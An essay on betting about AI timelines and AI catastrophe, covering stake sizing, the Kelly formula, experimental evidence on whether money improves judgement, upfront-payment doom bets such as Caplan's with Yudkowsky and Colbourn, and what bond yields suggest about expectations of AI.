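Greenblatt was unsure whether working out precise terms was worth the time, which would be roughly the same whether the stake was $100 or $100,000. Suppose his credence was 25%. Ignoring interest, the $50,000 version would be worth 0.25 × $50,000 − 0.75 × $10,000 = $5,000 to him, and a version with $10,000 upfront would be worth $1,000. If the two men needed several days to agree on what counts as automating an engineer, $1,000 would be poor pay. At a credence of 50%, the smaller version would be worth $4,000, and drafting time alone would be a weaker explanation for his reluctance.

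Drafting a bet takes work, which is a reason to bet a lot or not at all. It doesn't explain why anyone would ask for a small stake, unless they want something from the bet besides money. Bettors can reduce the work by sharing terms. The five parties to the growth bet use one set of clauses for $300,000 in stakes, so a day spent defining a "previous peak" was little work for the amount at stake.

### What a small sum can buy

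One of Sumner's readers, Don Geddis, agreed with his points but came to almost the opposite conclusion. Geddis recommends betting with friends for trivial amounts, with bragging rights as the real stake. While settling the terms, the friends often find that they don't disagree after all. If they do disagree, one of them later has to face a mistake that would have been easy to forget. According to the page on betting at LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, losing even a small bet can also make an error feel more real.

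Reputation can make people bet carefully even when the stakes are tiny. One former college poker player recalled a weekly game with a $1 buy-in. The players kept a ledger because the amounts were so small, and the ledger became a public ranking, which the competitive players cared about more than the money.

A small bet can lead to serious research. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) describes challenging the economist Justin Wolfers over whether markets need real money to make accurate forecasts. Each staked a bottle of wine, and they spent a football season collecting the data to settle the bet, which Wolfers lost.

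Small stakes are less useful for deterring bluffs. Suppose public attention from an even bet is worth $500 to someone who announces a 60% credence. If they really believe 10%, they expect to lose 80 cents per dollar staked, as before, so any stake above $625 makes the bluff a bad deal. If they really believe 45%, they expect to lose 10 cents per dollar, so the stake would have to exceed $5,000 to deter the exaggeration.

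A bet of a few hundred dollars can expose a complete bluff, but it does little to discourage people from overstating their confidence. In public arguments about AI, such exaggeration is probably more common than claiming a belief one doesn't hold at all. One critic of the betting culture around effective altruism sees public bets there as a way to gain status, and would be more impressed by repeated large winnings in an anonymous market.

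A bettor who wants to prove that a stated probability is exact needs a large stake or some other way to penalize exaggeration.

### Money already committed

The analyst Samo Burja had said on a podcast that he would bet on AGI arriving in perhaps 20 to 50 years, but not in the next five. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Nathan Helm-Burger offered him ten-to-one odds, staking $1,000 against Burja's $100 that it would arrive within five years. He proposed using an existing question on the forecasting site Metaculus to define AGI and decide the winner. This saved him from drafting his own terms, though a reader complained that the post itself did not set out the criteria.

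Helm-Burger wrote that he couldn't afford "an impressively large bet". He had left a well-paid job in machine learning three years earlier to work on AI safety, and he described the income he gave up as already committed to "a bet against the universe". He therefore offered 10:1 odds to make a small bet interesting.

Like Brundage, he needs a credence of about 91% to break even. If he believed 80%, he would expect to lose 0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $100 = $120, whereas staking the same $1,000 at even odds would have an expected gain of $600. The steep odds therefore make exaggeration costly without requiring a large stake. They also favor the other side. If Burja's credence was 5%, his expected gain was 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $100 = $945. But this method only suits people who are nearly certain, because someone who thinks AGI is slightly more likely than not within five years would expect to lose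 money by offering 10:1.

Giving up a salary may well be a larger sacrifice than any stake Helm-Burger could have offered, and it is good evidence that he takes AI seriously. It is weaker evidence about his timeline, because someone who expected AGI in 20 years might make the same career change. Unlike a bet, a career change also has no criterion for deciding whether he was right, and no opponent who wins money if he was wrong.

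His choice gives him a sound financial reason to keep the bet small. If AGI is slow to arrive, he will have spent years on a lower income preparing for it, and he will also owe Burja $1,000. A larger stake would add to a risk he already carries. Someone in his position who cared only about financial security might even bet the other way, as insurance.

Relationships can also limit a stake. Sumner would feel bad about losing, but if he won $50 from a friend, he would feel bad for the friend. Giving the stakes to charity, as Marcus and Brundage agreed to do, can ease this, but the loser's household still has less money.

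He worries about whether strangers will pay. Suppose A is 60% confident of winning an even bet. She will certainly pay if she loses, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that her opponent won't pay if she wins. That risk lowers her expected gain per dollar staked from 20 cents to 14 cents (0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.14). The risk of non-payment presumably grows with the stake, because a person who would pay $100 to protect their reputation might not pay $100,000.

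### The Kelly formula

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their wealth a gambler should put on a favourable bet. His answer suits someone who wants their wealth to grow as fast as possible over many bets. It also suits someone making a single bet who would be as pleased to double their wealth as they would be upset to halve it. Let *p* be the probability of winning and *b* the amount won per dollar staked. The share of wealth to stake is

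*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

The formula comes from maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, *p* log(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*). At the maximum, *pb*/(1 + *bf*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), and solving for *f* gives the result above. If *f* is zero or negative, the gambler should not bet.

At the 4:1 odds of the growth bet, the short-timeline bettor wins $4 for each dollar staked, so *b* = 4. With a credence of 40%, *f* = 0.4 − 0.6/4 = 0.25, or a quarter of the bettor's wealth. The long-timeline bettor wins 25 cents for each dollar staked, so *b* = 0.25. For this bettor, *p* is the probability that the event does *not* happen.

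| Credence that the event happens | Short-timeline bettor stakes | Long-timeline bettor stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | nothing | 75% of wealth |
| 10% | nothing | 50% |
| 15% | nothing | 25% |
| 20% | nothing | nothing |
| 25% | 6% | nothing |
| 30% | 13% | nothing |
| 40% | 25% | nothing |

Few people would stake three quarters of their savings on a hunch that something has only a 5% chance of happening, and they would be right to hesitate, because nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event precisely enough to justify that stake. On the long-timeline side, each percentage point added to the estimated chance lowers the stake by five percentage points of wealth. If a sceptic says 5% but 15% would have been more reasonable, the correct stake drops from 75% to 25%.

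An opponent's eagerness to bet is another reason for caution. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) mentions a 1982 theorem by the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, which implies that rational traders who start from the same beliefs would never trade with one another. If one offers a bet, the others infer that this trader has learned something and revise their beliefs until the bet no longer looks attractive. People who disagree about AI start from different beliefs, so they can both reasonably accept a bet, but if an opponent is keen to raise the stake, it is still worth asking what they might know.

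Suppose a short-timeline bettor has a credence of 40% in an event, and a well-informed economist offers to bet a large sum against it. The bettor thinks such a person would be twice as likely to make this offer if the event were not going to happen. The bettor's odds on the event were 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The offer halves them to 1 to 3, a credence of 25%. The Kelly stake becomes 0.25 − 0.75/4 = 0.0625, or about 6% of wealth.

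With $100,000, this bettor would reduce the stake from $25,000 to $6,250. They still disagree with the economist and expect to profit, but they bet three quarters less because they give the economist's view modest weight. Someone who saw only the reduction might wrongly think the bettor had become afraid to bet.

The smaller stake is also safer if the bettor doesn't know how far to defer. If 40% is right, staking a quarter of one's wealth is as good to a Kelly bettor as a guaranteed 11% increase in wealth, and staking 6.25% is as good as a guaranteed 5% increase. If 25% is right, the larger stake is as bad as a guaranteed loss of about 4%, while the smaller one is still slightly better than not betting.

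The formula doesn't account for the years before a bet on AI pays out, or for money being more useful under one outcome than the other, as many short-timeline bettors expect. It is also unclear what should count as wealth. A 25-year-old engineer with $20,000 in savings and decades of salary ahead can recover from losing those savings more easily than a pensioner with the same amount. But if AI might soon take the engineer's job, that future salary is uncertain.

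Even so, the formula shows that most stakes are modest. At a credence of 30%, MacAskill's $10,000 would be the full Kelly stake for someone with $80,000. At 5%, Moll's $40,000 would be the full stake for someone with about $53,000. In either case, anyone with the same credence and more money would be betting less than the full Kelly stake.

### Whether larger stakes improve judgement

Grilo has argued that people investigate their views more when they could win or lose money. Another member of the Effective Altruism Forum objected that he had seen no evidence that bets help, and said that the people who made them had not been right more often. Experiments provide some evidence that stakes increase effort, but much less that they improve accuracy.

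In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi on problems that people commonly get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people first think of 10. In another, students had to estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive scan, when the disease is rare and the test sometimes gives false alarms. The correct answer is about 8%, but many people ignore how rare the disease is and give a much higher figure. The remaining tasks tested whether an irrelevant number would influence students' estimates, and whether they could choose the right cards to check a rule.

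Each student first answered two questions with no bonus. The researchers then randomly assigned each session a possible bonus of 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130) for two questions of a different kind. The larger sum was 108% of the median student's monthly income.

With the larger bonus, students spent about 40% longer on the questions. On puzzles like the bat and ball, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. No other task showed a statistically significant improvement, and on the abstract version of the medical problem the share fell from 11% to about 8%. The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the two most abstract tasks, but gains of up to 14 or 18 points remain possible on the more intuitive versions. The researchers also asked 68 experimental economists and students of the field to predict the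 results. These forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% on average between the small and the large bonus.

Enke and colleagues suggest that the students lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder did not help them find it. AI forecasters might have the same difficulty. Someone who ignores how rarely economies have grown by 15% a year may still ignore it with $10,000 at stake. But the students had only minutes to answer, and they already had the information they needed for most of the questions. A bettor has weeks to read and consult people before agreeing to terms. The experiment did not test whether money encourages such research, which is most of what Grilo had in mind. The students also could not lose any of their own money.

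The football study that began with the wine bet compared forecasts by people who could seek out whatever information they liked. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, collected prices for 208 professional American football games in the autumn of 2003. People traded with their own money on TradeSports and with play money on NewsFutures, though the richest NewsFutures players could exchange theirs for a few prizes worth hundreds of dollars. The researchers treated the last price before noon on game day as the market's forecast.

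| | Real money | Play money |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average probability given to the losing team | 43.9% | 43.6% |
| Rank after 14 weeks in a contest with 1,947 people | 12th | 11th |

The differences were far too small to be statistically significant. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues proposed that two effects had cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information. Play money gives more influence to people who have forecast well, because nobody can inherit it or earn it at another job.

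Football is a favourable case for play money, as the study acknowledges, because fans and journalists examine every team whether or not they bet. Obscure questions about AI attract less unpaid research, so real money might matter more for them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of forecasts about people's personal goals, summarises earlier evidence that play money does about as well as real money for sports, but that real money improved accuracy for other events.

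More recent comparisons of political forecasts disagree. Hypermind (2026), a play-money market that Servan-Schreiber runs, analysed 1,141 of its own markets, mostly on politics and economics. It found that its accuracy was roughly level with that of Polymarket and Kalshi, the largest real-money sites. Hypermind has an obvious interest in that result, and the sites had listed very few identical questions. Servan-Schreiber also reports that Hypermind beat two real-money markets on Brexit, Trump's nomination and victory, and Emmanuel Macron's election in France, though that comparison covers only four events.

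Crane and Strumpf used the Brier score to compare markets with different limits on stakes. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. For the 2024 US presidential race, markets without a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. But these scores come from a single race, which Trump won. PredictIt gave him an average of 53% and the uncapped markets 57–60%, so the ranking shows only which markets favoured him more. In the two Senate races that PredictIt covered, it scored almost the same as Kalshi (0.119 and 0.117).

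Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, ranked the same sites in the opposite order. Across more than 2,500 markets from the last five weeks of the campaign, 93% of those on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. As *Price as Focal Point* (2026) explains, this measures only whether a market favored the correct outcome, so a correct forecast of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. The sites also listed different questions, and PredictIt's may have been easier. Neither study isolates the effect of the cap, and both concern crowds, whose errors can cancel out, rather than bets between two people.

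A large stake might also worsen the bettor's judgement by giving them a reason to hope for one result. A researcher who stood to lose $50,000 if AI advanced quickly might find evidence of slow progress more convincing than evidence of fast progress. Colleagues might discount the researcher's opinions whether or not the bias was real, so people who advise others on timelines have a sensible reason to keep their stakes small.

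Data on traders offer little support for this worry. Crane and Strumpf found that on PredictIt in 2016, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%, despite the low limit. On Kalshi in 2024, the link between the politics of a trader's neighbourhood and the side they took was clearest among casual traders and disappeared among those with more than 100 trades, who accounted for most of the money. But heavy traders may have been less partisan to begin with. They can also sell when they change their minds, whereas someone in a private bet usually has to wait for the result. Experiments on how people revise a belief after committing to it are more relevant to private bets.

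### Stakes as a share of income

Grilo has suggested sizing bets by the bettor's income, with stakes of at least 1% of annual income after tax and ideally at least 10%. For someone who takes home $30,000 a year, that means at least $300 and ideally at least $3,000. If enough money is at stake, he expects people to either decline or investigate seriously before accepting.

The Nairobi experiment came close to testing this range. The larger bonus was 108% of monthly income, or 9% of yearly income, which is almost Grilo's ideal. The smaller bonus was 0.09% of yearly income. Students worked longer for the bonus that was a hundred times larger, as he would predict, but they clearly improved on only one type of problem. The main argument for his proposal therefore has to be that stakes show how sincere people are.

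For that purpose, the two ends of his range are very different. If the person who announces 60% but believes 45% has an income of $30,000 and makes an even bet, the exaggeration has an expected cost of $30 when the stake is 1% of income and $300 when it is 10%. Many people would pay $30 for a little attention. At 10%, the expected cost starts to be noticeable, and many people could still survive losing the stake.

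The upper figure also fits reasonably well with the Kelly formula. Someone whose savings equal two years' income would stake 5% of their wealth if they bet Grilo's 10% of annual income. At 4:1, that is the Kelly stake for a short-timeline bettor with a credence of 24%, close to the 25% in the example of deferring to an economist. Betting 1% of income would stake 0.5% of their wealth, which is the Kelly stake for a credence of 20.4%, just above the break-even point of 20%. Someone who claims a credence of 40% and stakes that little is clearly not trying to maximise the growth of their wealth.

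Scaling the stake to income makes bets between people of different means easier to interpret. A stake of $1,000 is 1% of income for someone who takes home $100,000 and more than 3% for someone who takes home $30,000. Scaling does not help the two sides agree on an amount, because the odds set the ratio between their stakes regardless of income. If two people with the same income bet at 4:1, one risks four times as large a share of it as the other. Scaling also does not remove the work of drafting the bet. For a student on $10,000 a year, 1% is $100, which would hardly pay for an afternoon spent negotiating terms.

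Income can also be a poor guide to what a person can afford. A retired investor may have a low income but millions in savings, and a well-paid parent may have nothing left at the end of the month. Helm-Burger presumably reduced his income by leaving industry, so the rule would require a smaller stake from him because of a sacrifice he offers as proof that he is serious. Readers also usually can't check a bettor's income or savings, and few bettors would want to publish them.

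## Paying a winner who expects money to lose its value

The Kelly formula assumes that winnings are equally useful in every future. Many short-timeline bettors expect otherwise. If AI makes everybody rich, they win when they no longer need the money, and if AI kills everybody, nobody is left to collect. Long-timeline bettors don't have this problem, because they win only if life continues roughly as before.

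In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) describe two extremes in which an investor today would pay nothing for a future dollar: human extinction, and a world where everyone can already consume as much as they like. Two people can therefore disagree completely about whether AI will turn out well and still agree that a payout afterwards is worthless.

Money could also become more valuable. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and the households that are richest at the time control most of the AI labour. In the model, interest rates climb to 10–16% before AI arrives. Someone who expects this future has a good reason to want the winnings.

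### How much longer the odds must be

Let *p* be the short-timeline bettor's credence, *W* the amount they would win and *L* the amount they would lose. Let *m* be the value of a dollar to them if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. They win with probability *p*, and each dollar won is worth only *m* ordinary dollars. They lose with probability 1 − *p*, and each dollar lost is an ordinary one. The bet is worth taking if

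*p*·*m*·*W* > (1 − *p*)·*L*,

or equivalently if *W*/*L* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(*p*·*m*).

Someone with a credence of 50% who values money equally in all outcomes (*m* = 1) will accept anything better than even odds. If *m* is 0.1, the same person needs odds of 0.5/(0.5 × 0.1), or 10:1. An onlooker who doesn't know about *m* will conclude from this that their credence is about 1/11, or 9%.

The table gives the credence that such an onlooker would infer from the worst odds a bettor will accept.

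| Actual credence | *m* = 1 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

The value of *m* depends on the event. A Kelly bettor values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth, so *m* = 0.1 means being ten times richer if the event happens. In the 2026 bet on US growth, the threshold is 15% in a year. If the short-timeline bettor's own income rises by that much, *m* is 1/1.15, or 0.87, and the credence needed at 4:1 rises only from 20% to 22%. The adjustment becomes large if growth goes far beyond the threshold, or if the bettor expects 15% growth to lead soon to a catastrophe.

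Longer odds can solve the problem if both sides agree about *m*. If A's credence is 60% and B's is 20%, then at *m* = 1, A accepts anything above 0.67:1 and B goes up to 4:1. If both think *m* would be 0.1, A needs about 6.7:1, but B will go up to 40:1, because the money B would lose would also have lost most of its value. B's limit is still six times A's. But sceptics often doubt that AI would change the value of money much even if it met the criterion. If B thinks *m* is 1 and A still thinks it is 0.1, B won't go above 4:1 and A won't accept less than 6.7:1, so they can't bet even though their credences are 40 points apart. If A thinks *m* is zero, A won't accept any odds.

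The same condition has a strange result for the other side of the bet. Someone with a credence of 50% and an *m* of 0.1 should be willing to risk $1,000 *against* the event to win anything more than $100, because they would lose the $1,000 only if the event happened, when it would be worth $100 to them. So a person who bets on long timelines may expect short ones.

### Paying at the start

An upfront-payment bet gets around *m* by having the long-timeline bettor pay at the start. The short-timeline bettor repays a larger sum if the event has not happened by the agreed date. Ryan Greenblatt offered Vasco Grilo a bet of this form, but people have mostly used it for bets on the end of the world.

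Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may kill everyone, once proposed a version in gold. One person would pay an ounce a year from 2010 to 2020, and the other would pay back two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030 unless gold had become worthless. The economist Garett Jones described a similar contract on Econlib (2012) and called it an "uninsurance policy", because the seller collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. He thought a prophet of doom might promise $2 in twelve years for $1 today with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it, which is about 6% or 12% a year.

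Let *X* be the payment at the start and *R* the repayment. Ignoring interest, the short-timeline bettor should accept if *X* > (1 − *p*)·*R*. The condition doesn't depend on *m* because no money changes hands after the event. If the repayment is double the payment, a credence above 50% is enough. But the bettor needs a use for the money before the event.

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for US inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would still owe the money if he survived a disaster that killed almost everyone. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control.

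Money that doubles in 13 years earns about 5.5% a year, since 1.055^13 is roughly 2. Because the repayment rises with consumer prices, this is a real interest rate, meaning the return above inflation. Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real rates would stay below 5.5%.

Grilo made a much larger bet in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000, adjusted for inflation since April 2024.

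In 2026 Colbourn also accepted Yudkowsky's terms, with a larger stake. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan likes these terms much better than the original terms because he will double his money in under four years. He says pessimists ought to like them better too, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

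| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if the world survives | Time | Real interest per year | Break-even credence in doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3 years 8 months | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 years | at least 19% | about 40% |

The last column is for a pessimist who values $1 now and $1.05 in a year, after inflation, equally and who has no other way to borrow. Such a person could have accepted Yudkowsky's terms with a credence in doom of only 6%. The bet made Yudkowsky's warning memorable, but it is a very weak measure of his beliefs. Colbourn's two bets seem to require a much higher credence in doom, provided he has no other way to borrow.

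### Why not take out a loan?

Critics have said since the beginning that these bets are just loans. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's gold scheme would only reproduce ordinary interest rates, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. The rule in *Betting on bad futures* is to borrow if you think the world will end soon and lend if you think it won't.

Suppose a bank will lend *X* today for a repayment of *B*, while a sceptic offers *X* today for a repayment of *R*. The pessimist receives the same amount at the start in both cases, and repays nothing in both cases if the world ends. The expected repayment is (1 − *p*)·*B* on the loan and (1 − *p*)·*R* on the bet. The loan is cheaper if

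(1 − *p*)·*B* < (1 − *p*)·*R*.

The factor 1 − *p* is on both sides, so it cancels, leaving *B* < *R*. Someone who thinks doom has a 1% chance and someone who thinks it has a 99% chance should make the same choice.

One critic estimated that Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000 and repaid about 15,000 four years later, roughly 11% a year. At a 50% chance of doom, the expected repayment is 7,500 on the loan and, even before inflation, 10,000 on the bet. At 90%, the figures are 1,500 and 2,000, so the loan is a quarter cheaper in both cases.

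A sceptic can make the same comparison. If the world ends, Caplan loses his bonds as well as the money Yudkowsky would have owed him, so he only needs to compare what each would return if the world survives. That is why he said he would have offered the same terms for the end of the world from any cause. His willingness to pay $100 is evidence that he thought 5.5% was a good rate and that Yudkowsky would pay, but it is hardly evidence that he thought doom was unlikely.

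A larger repayment doesn't make the bet a better test. If Caplan had asked for $400 instead of $200, Yudkowsky would have had even more reason to borrow from a bank instead. The bet reveals something about doom only once the pessimist has no cheaper credit left. The probability of doom does affect how much someone should borrow in total, and Caplan remarks that he has never met a pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years.

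In practice, a bank may refuse to lend. Colbourn replied that he had tried and failed to get a mortgage because lenders cared about his income, which was small and irregular, rather than his assets. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that rate might rise above 15% over five years, and he could lose the collateral. Borrowing against shares was similarly risky because a fall in the market could force him to sell. A bet at a fixed rate with no collateral was worth paying extra for, though it's unclear whether it was worth as much as 21%.

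He also wanted publicity. For nearly a year he had offered similar terms on X for up to $250,000, and the only taker had bet about $30. A loan would not have shown anyone that he was serious, whereas the bet with Grilo drew a long public discussion and several more offers. He also thought $10,000 would do much more good at PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027. These motives are reasonable, but they make it harder to infer his credence from the bet. If a loan would have cost €5,000 less, he may have been paying €5,000 for attention. Another critic thought it slightly harmful to present a bet that loses money as a statement of belief when its real purpose was marketing.

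Even if no bank will lend, a pessimist who receives €10,000 and keeps €20,000 in reserve to be sure of repaying has €10,000 less to spend before the deadline than someone who never made the bet. Spending the reserve removes this problem but leaves the other side with little hope of repayment. Colbourn answered that he gave the world about an even chance of lasting beyond five years and was keeping about half his money for that future anyway, so the reserve took little from what he would otherwise have spent. He also hoped that his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency would more than double if the world survived, in which case he could repay Grilo out of the gains. Repayment would then depend partly on how those investments performed.

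One of Jones's readers noted that a house is a better reserve than cash because the owner can mortgage it, spend the money and still live there. Colbourn considered offering a rental house as security, but he had heard that a court might not enforce the contract.

Grilo could otherwise have left the €10,000 in a global share fund. He assumed a real return of 5% a year, which would make it about €12,000 by January 2028. The promised payout was €20,000, so the bet was worth taking if he expected to receive at least 60% of that, and he expected to receive 90%. His tiny estimate of extinction risk barely affected this calculation.

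### Payment in shares

Bettors who expect a boom rather than a catastrophe can still settle at the end, but set the stakes in stock rather than cash. In the growth bet described in Bet On It, if Matthew Barnett wins by January 2043, Ted Sanders owes him the value of $4,000 of VOO, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, bought at its closing price on 1 July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett owes Sanders the value of $1,000 of VOO bought at the same price. Caplan's own version with Barnett depends only on world output and sets $2,000 of the S&P 500 against $500, at prices from 27 July 2023. Caplan explains that $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum by 2043 if Barnett were right.

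Let *s* be the value of a share if the boom happens, divided by its value if it doesn't. Barnett should then accept if

*p*·*m*·*s*·*W* > (1 − *p*)·*L*.

Suppose a boom would multiply both Barnett's wealth and share prices by ten. If he values money as a Kelly bettor does, *m* is 0.1 and *s* is 10, so they cancel. Winning $20,000 in the boom is then worth as much to him as winning $2,000 without it, so he needs a credence of only 20% to accept 4:1 odds.

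The cancellation depends on share prices rising as much as the winner's wealth. Much of the profit from AI might go to private companies outside the index, or governments might tax it away. If Barnett became ten times richer but shares only tripled, *m*·*s* would be 0.3, and he would need a credence of 45% at 4:1. Extra money may also lose value faster as people get richer than it does for a Kelly bettor. Andrews and Farboodi use a common assumption under which someone ten times richer values a dollar only a hundredth as much. *m*·*s* would then be 0.1 even if share prices rose tenfold. Changing the unit of payment also doesn't help if the winner is dead when the bet is settled.

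The sceptic can cover a debt set in share units, however large it grows, by buying the shares at the start. If Caplan bought $2,000 of the index in July 2023 and held it, he would have exactly what he owed if he lost. He would have to tie up the money for almost twenty years, but he would keep the growth if he won.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky adjusts the stakes for consumer prices. This preserves what $5,000 can buy but ignores how rich the winner has become. Karnofsky can win through either a boom or a collapse. Suppose world output would otherwise double and his income follows it. If he is a Kelly bettor, a dollar is worth half as much to him when output quadruples as when it doubles, and four times as much when output halves. The "famine" half of the bet, which pays him after a collapse, therefore works like insurance, as long as Caplan can still pay.

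### Charities, influence and time

When the stakes go to charity, the payout can still be worthwhile if the winner is too rich to need the money, or even dead, because its value depends on how useful the charity finds it. On Long Bets, both sides pay at the start and the site invests the money. Gwern reports that half of the growth goes to the Long Now Foundation, which runs the site, and the rest goes to the winner's charity along with the stakes. A charity that fights malaria might still need the money in a booming economy. One that works to prevent an AI catastrophe might have no use for it after AI has become uncontrollable, or after the danger has passed, so paying that charity in advance makes more sense.

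Colbourn and Grilo's bet worked partly because they cared about charities that needed money at different times. Colbourn wanted money for AI campaigning immediately. Grilo planned to give his winnings to The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, and expected donations to achieve almost as much there in January 2028 as in 2024. He estimated that the bet would add about $8,700 to his donations.

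Some people have suggested betting shares of future wealth. For example, one person might receive 1% of the other's net worth if the event happens and pay 2% of their own if it doesn't. To a Kelly bettor, losing 2% is equally bad at any level of wealth, so the stakes adjust to a boom without relying on share prices. The bet also covers other resources that might matter after money stops mattering, such as energy or political influence. But somebody would have to value these resources, and a loser who has become very powerful might be hard to hold to the agreement.

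Daniel Kokotajlo rejected this suggestion when a reader put it to him. He wanted to help the arrival of advanced AI go well and cared relatively little about his influence afterwards. He would rather have had some of the other person's influence now and given back some of his own later. He had already offered three trades to people with longer timelines:

- He would pay them now if they promised to admit publicly that he was right, and to give him a platform, should they later come round to his view.
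- He would pay them for a two-hour recorded conversation about timelines, with the right to ask for another two hours later.
- They would spend a fixed percentage of their working hours on projects of his choice for five years, and he would then do the same for them for the rest of his life.

The exchange of working hours is an upfront-payment bet with labour in place of money. If Kokotajlo had 30 working years left after the first five, he would give back six hours for every hour he received. That is a bad deal for someone who values all years equally, but not for someone who thinks the next five may decide everything. He acknowledged that the exchange was probably too much to ask of most people. He also saw that making someone pay for an admission gives them a reason never to make it.

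The conversation was the easiest to price. One person who replied was willing to sell an hour for $1,000, so the four hours would cost at most $4,000. Kokotajlo said he might pay that. The other person doubted that talking would lead to much, because in their experience people rarely behaved differently after such discussions, even when they said they had changed their minds.

### Betting on survival

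Pessimists can also bet on events that would make their own survival more likely. One proposal is to bet that the United States will halt the building of data centres before 2030 or sign a serious AI agreement with China. A pessimist who wins such a bet expects to live to spend the money, while one who loses gives up money they expected to have little time to use.

The acceptance condition still applies, but now *m* is greater than 1. Suppose a pessimist gives a halt to data centres a 10% chance, and thinks they would have an 80% chance of surviving with the halt and a 20% chance without it. If money would be worthless to them after death, *m* is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They should accept odds above 0.9/(0.1 × 4), or 2.25:1, while a person who valued money equally in both cases would need odds above 9:1. An onlooker who saw the pessimist accept odds near 2.25:1 might infer that they give the halt a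 31% chance.

It's also easier to find an opponent, because the other side only has to think that politicians won't act and doesn't need an opinion about AI. This is also the proposal's main weakness as a test of belief, since the pessimist could win or lose without anyone learning whether AI was dangerous. If many pessimists bet this way, they could also push up the market's estimate of the policy's chances, which other people use as a forecast.

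Readers raised two more objections. First, if a pessimist bets $100 that a policy will be adopted, someone else can win that $100 by blocking it, and in the meantime the pessimist can't spend the money on campaigning. Second, someone who wants to use the winnings to reduce the danger may have little to spend them on if an excellent law passes. The money might be most useful if a mediocre law passes or a good one narrowly fails, but it is hard to write a bet that pays only in those cases.

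### What interest rates add

Anyone who saves or borrows can make a version of this bet in the bond market. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would be high, because people who expected to be rich or dead would see less need to save. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors expected AI to take longer or they were badly wrong.

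One objection is that an investor who knows better than the market can't easily correct it, because the profit may arrive only once it is useless. If so, interest rates will respond only when millions of ordinary savers change their plans. But investors who expected rapid AI progress made money from shares in companies such as Nvidia well before any transformation, so they had a much better way to bet than trading bonds.

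Evidence from the bond market conflicts with the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds at the time of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the annual returns that bond buyers receive, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. In the standard model, a fall in yields would mean that investors had come to expect less growth or to think an extreme outcome less likely.

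*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models that anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, and the effect over all releases was close to zero. A newer economic model by Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), could explain a fall. In it, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero. A low rate is therefore poor evidence that investors expect little from AI.

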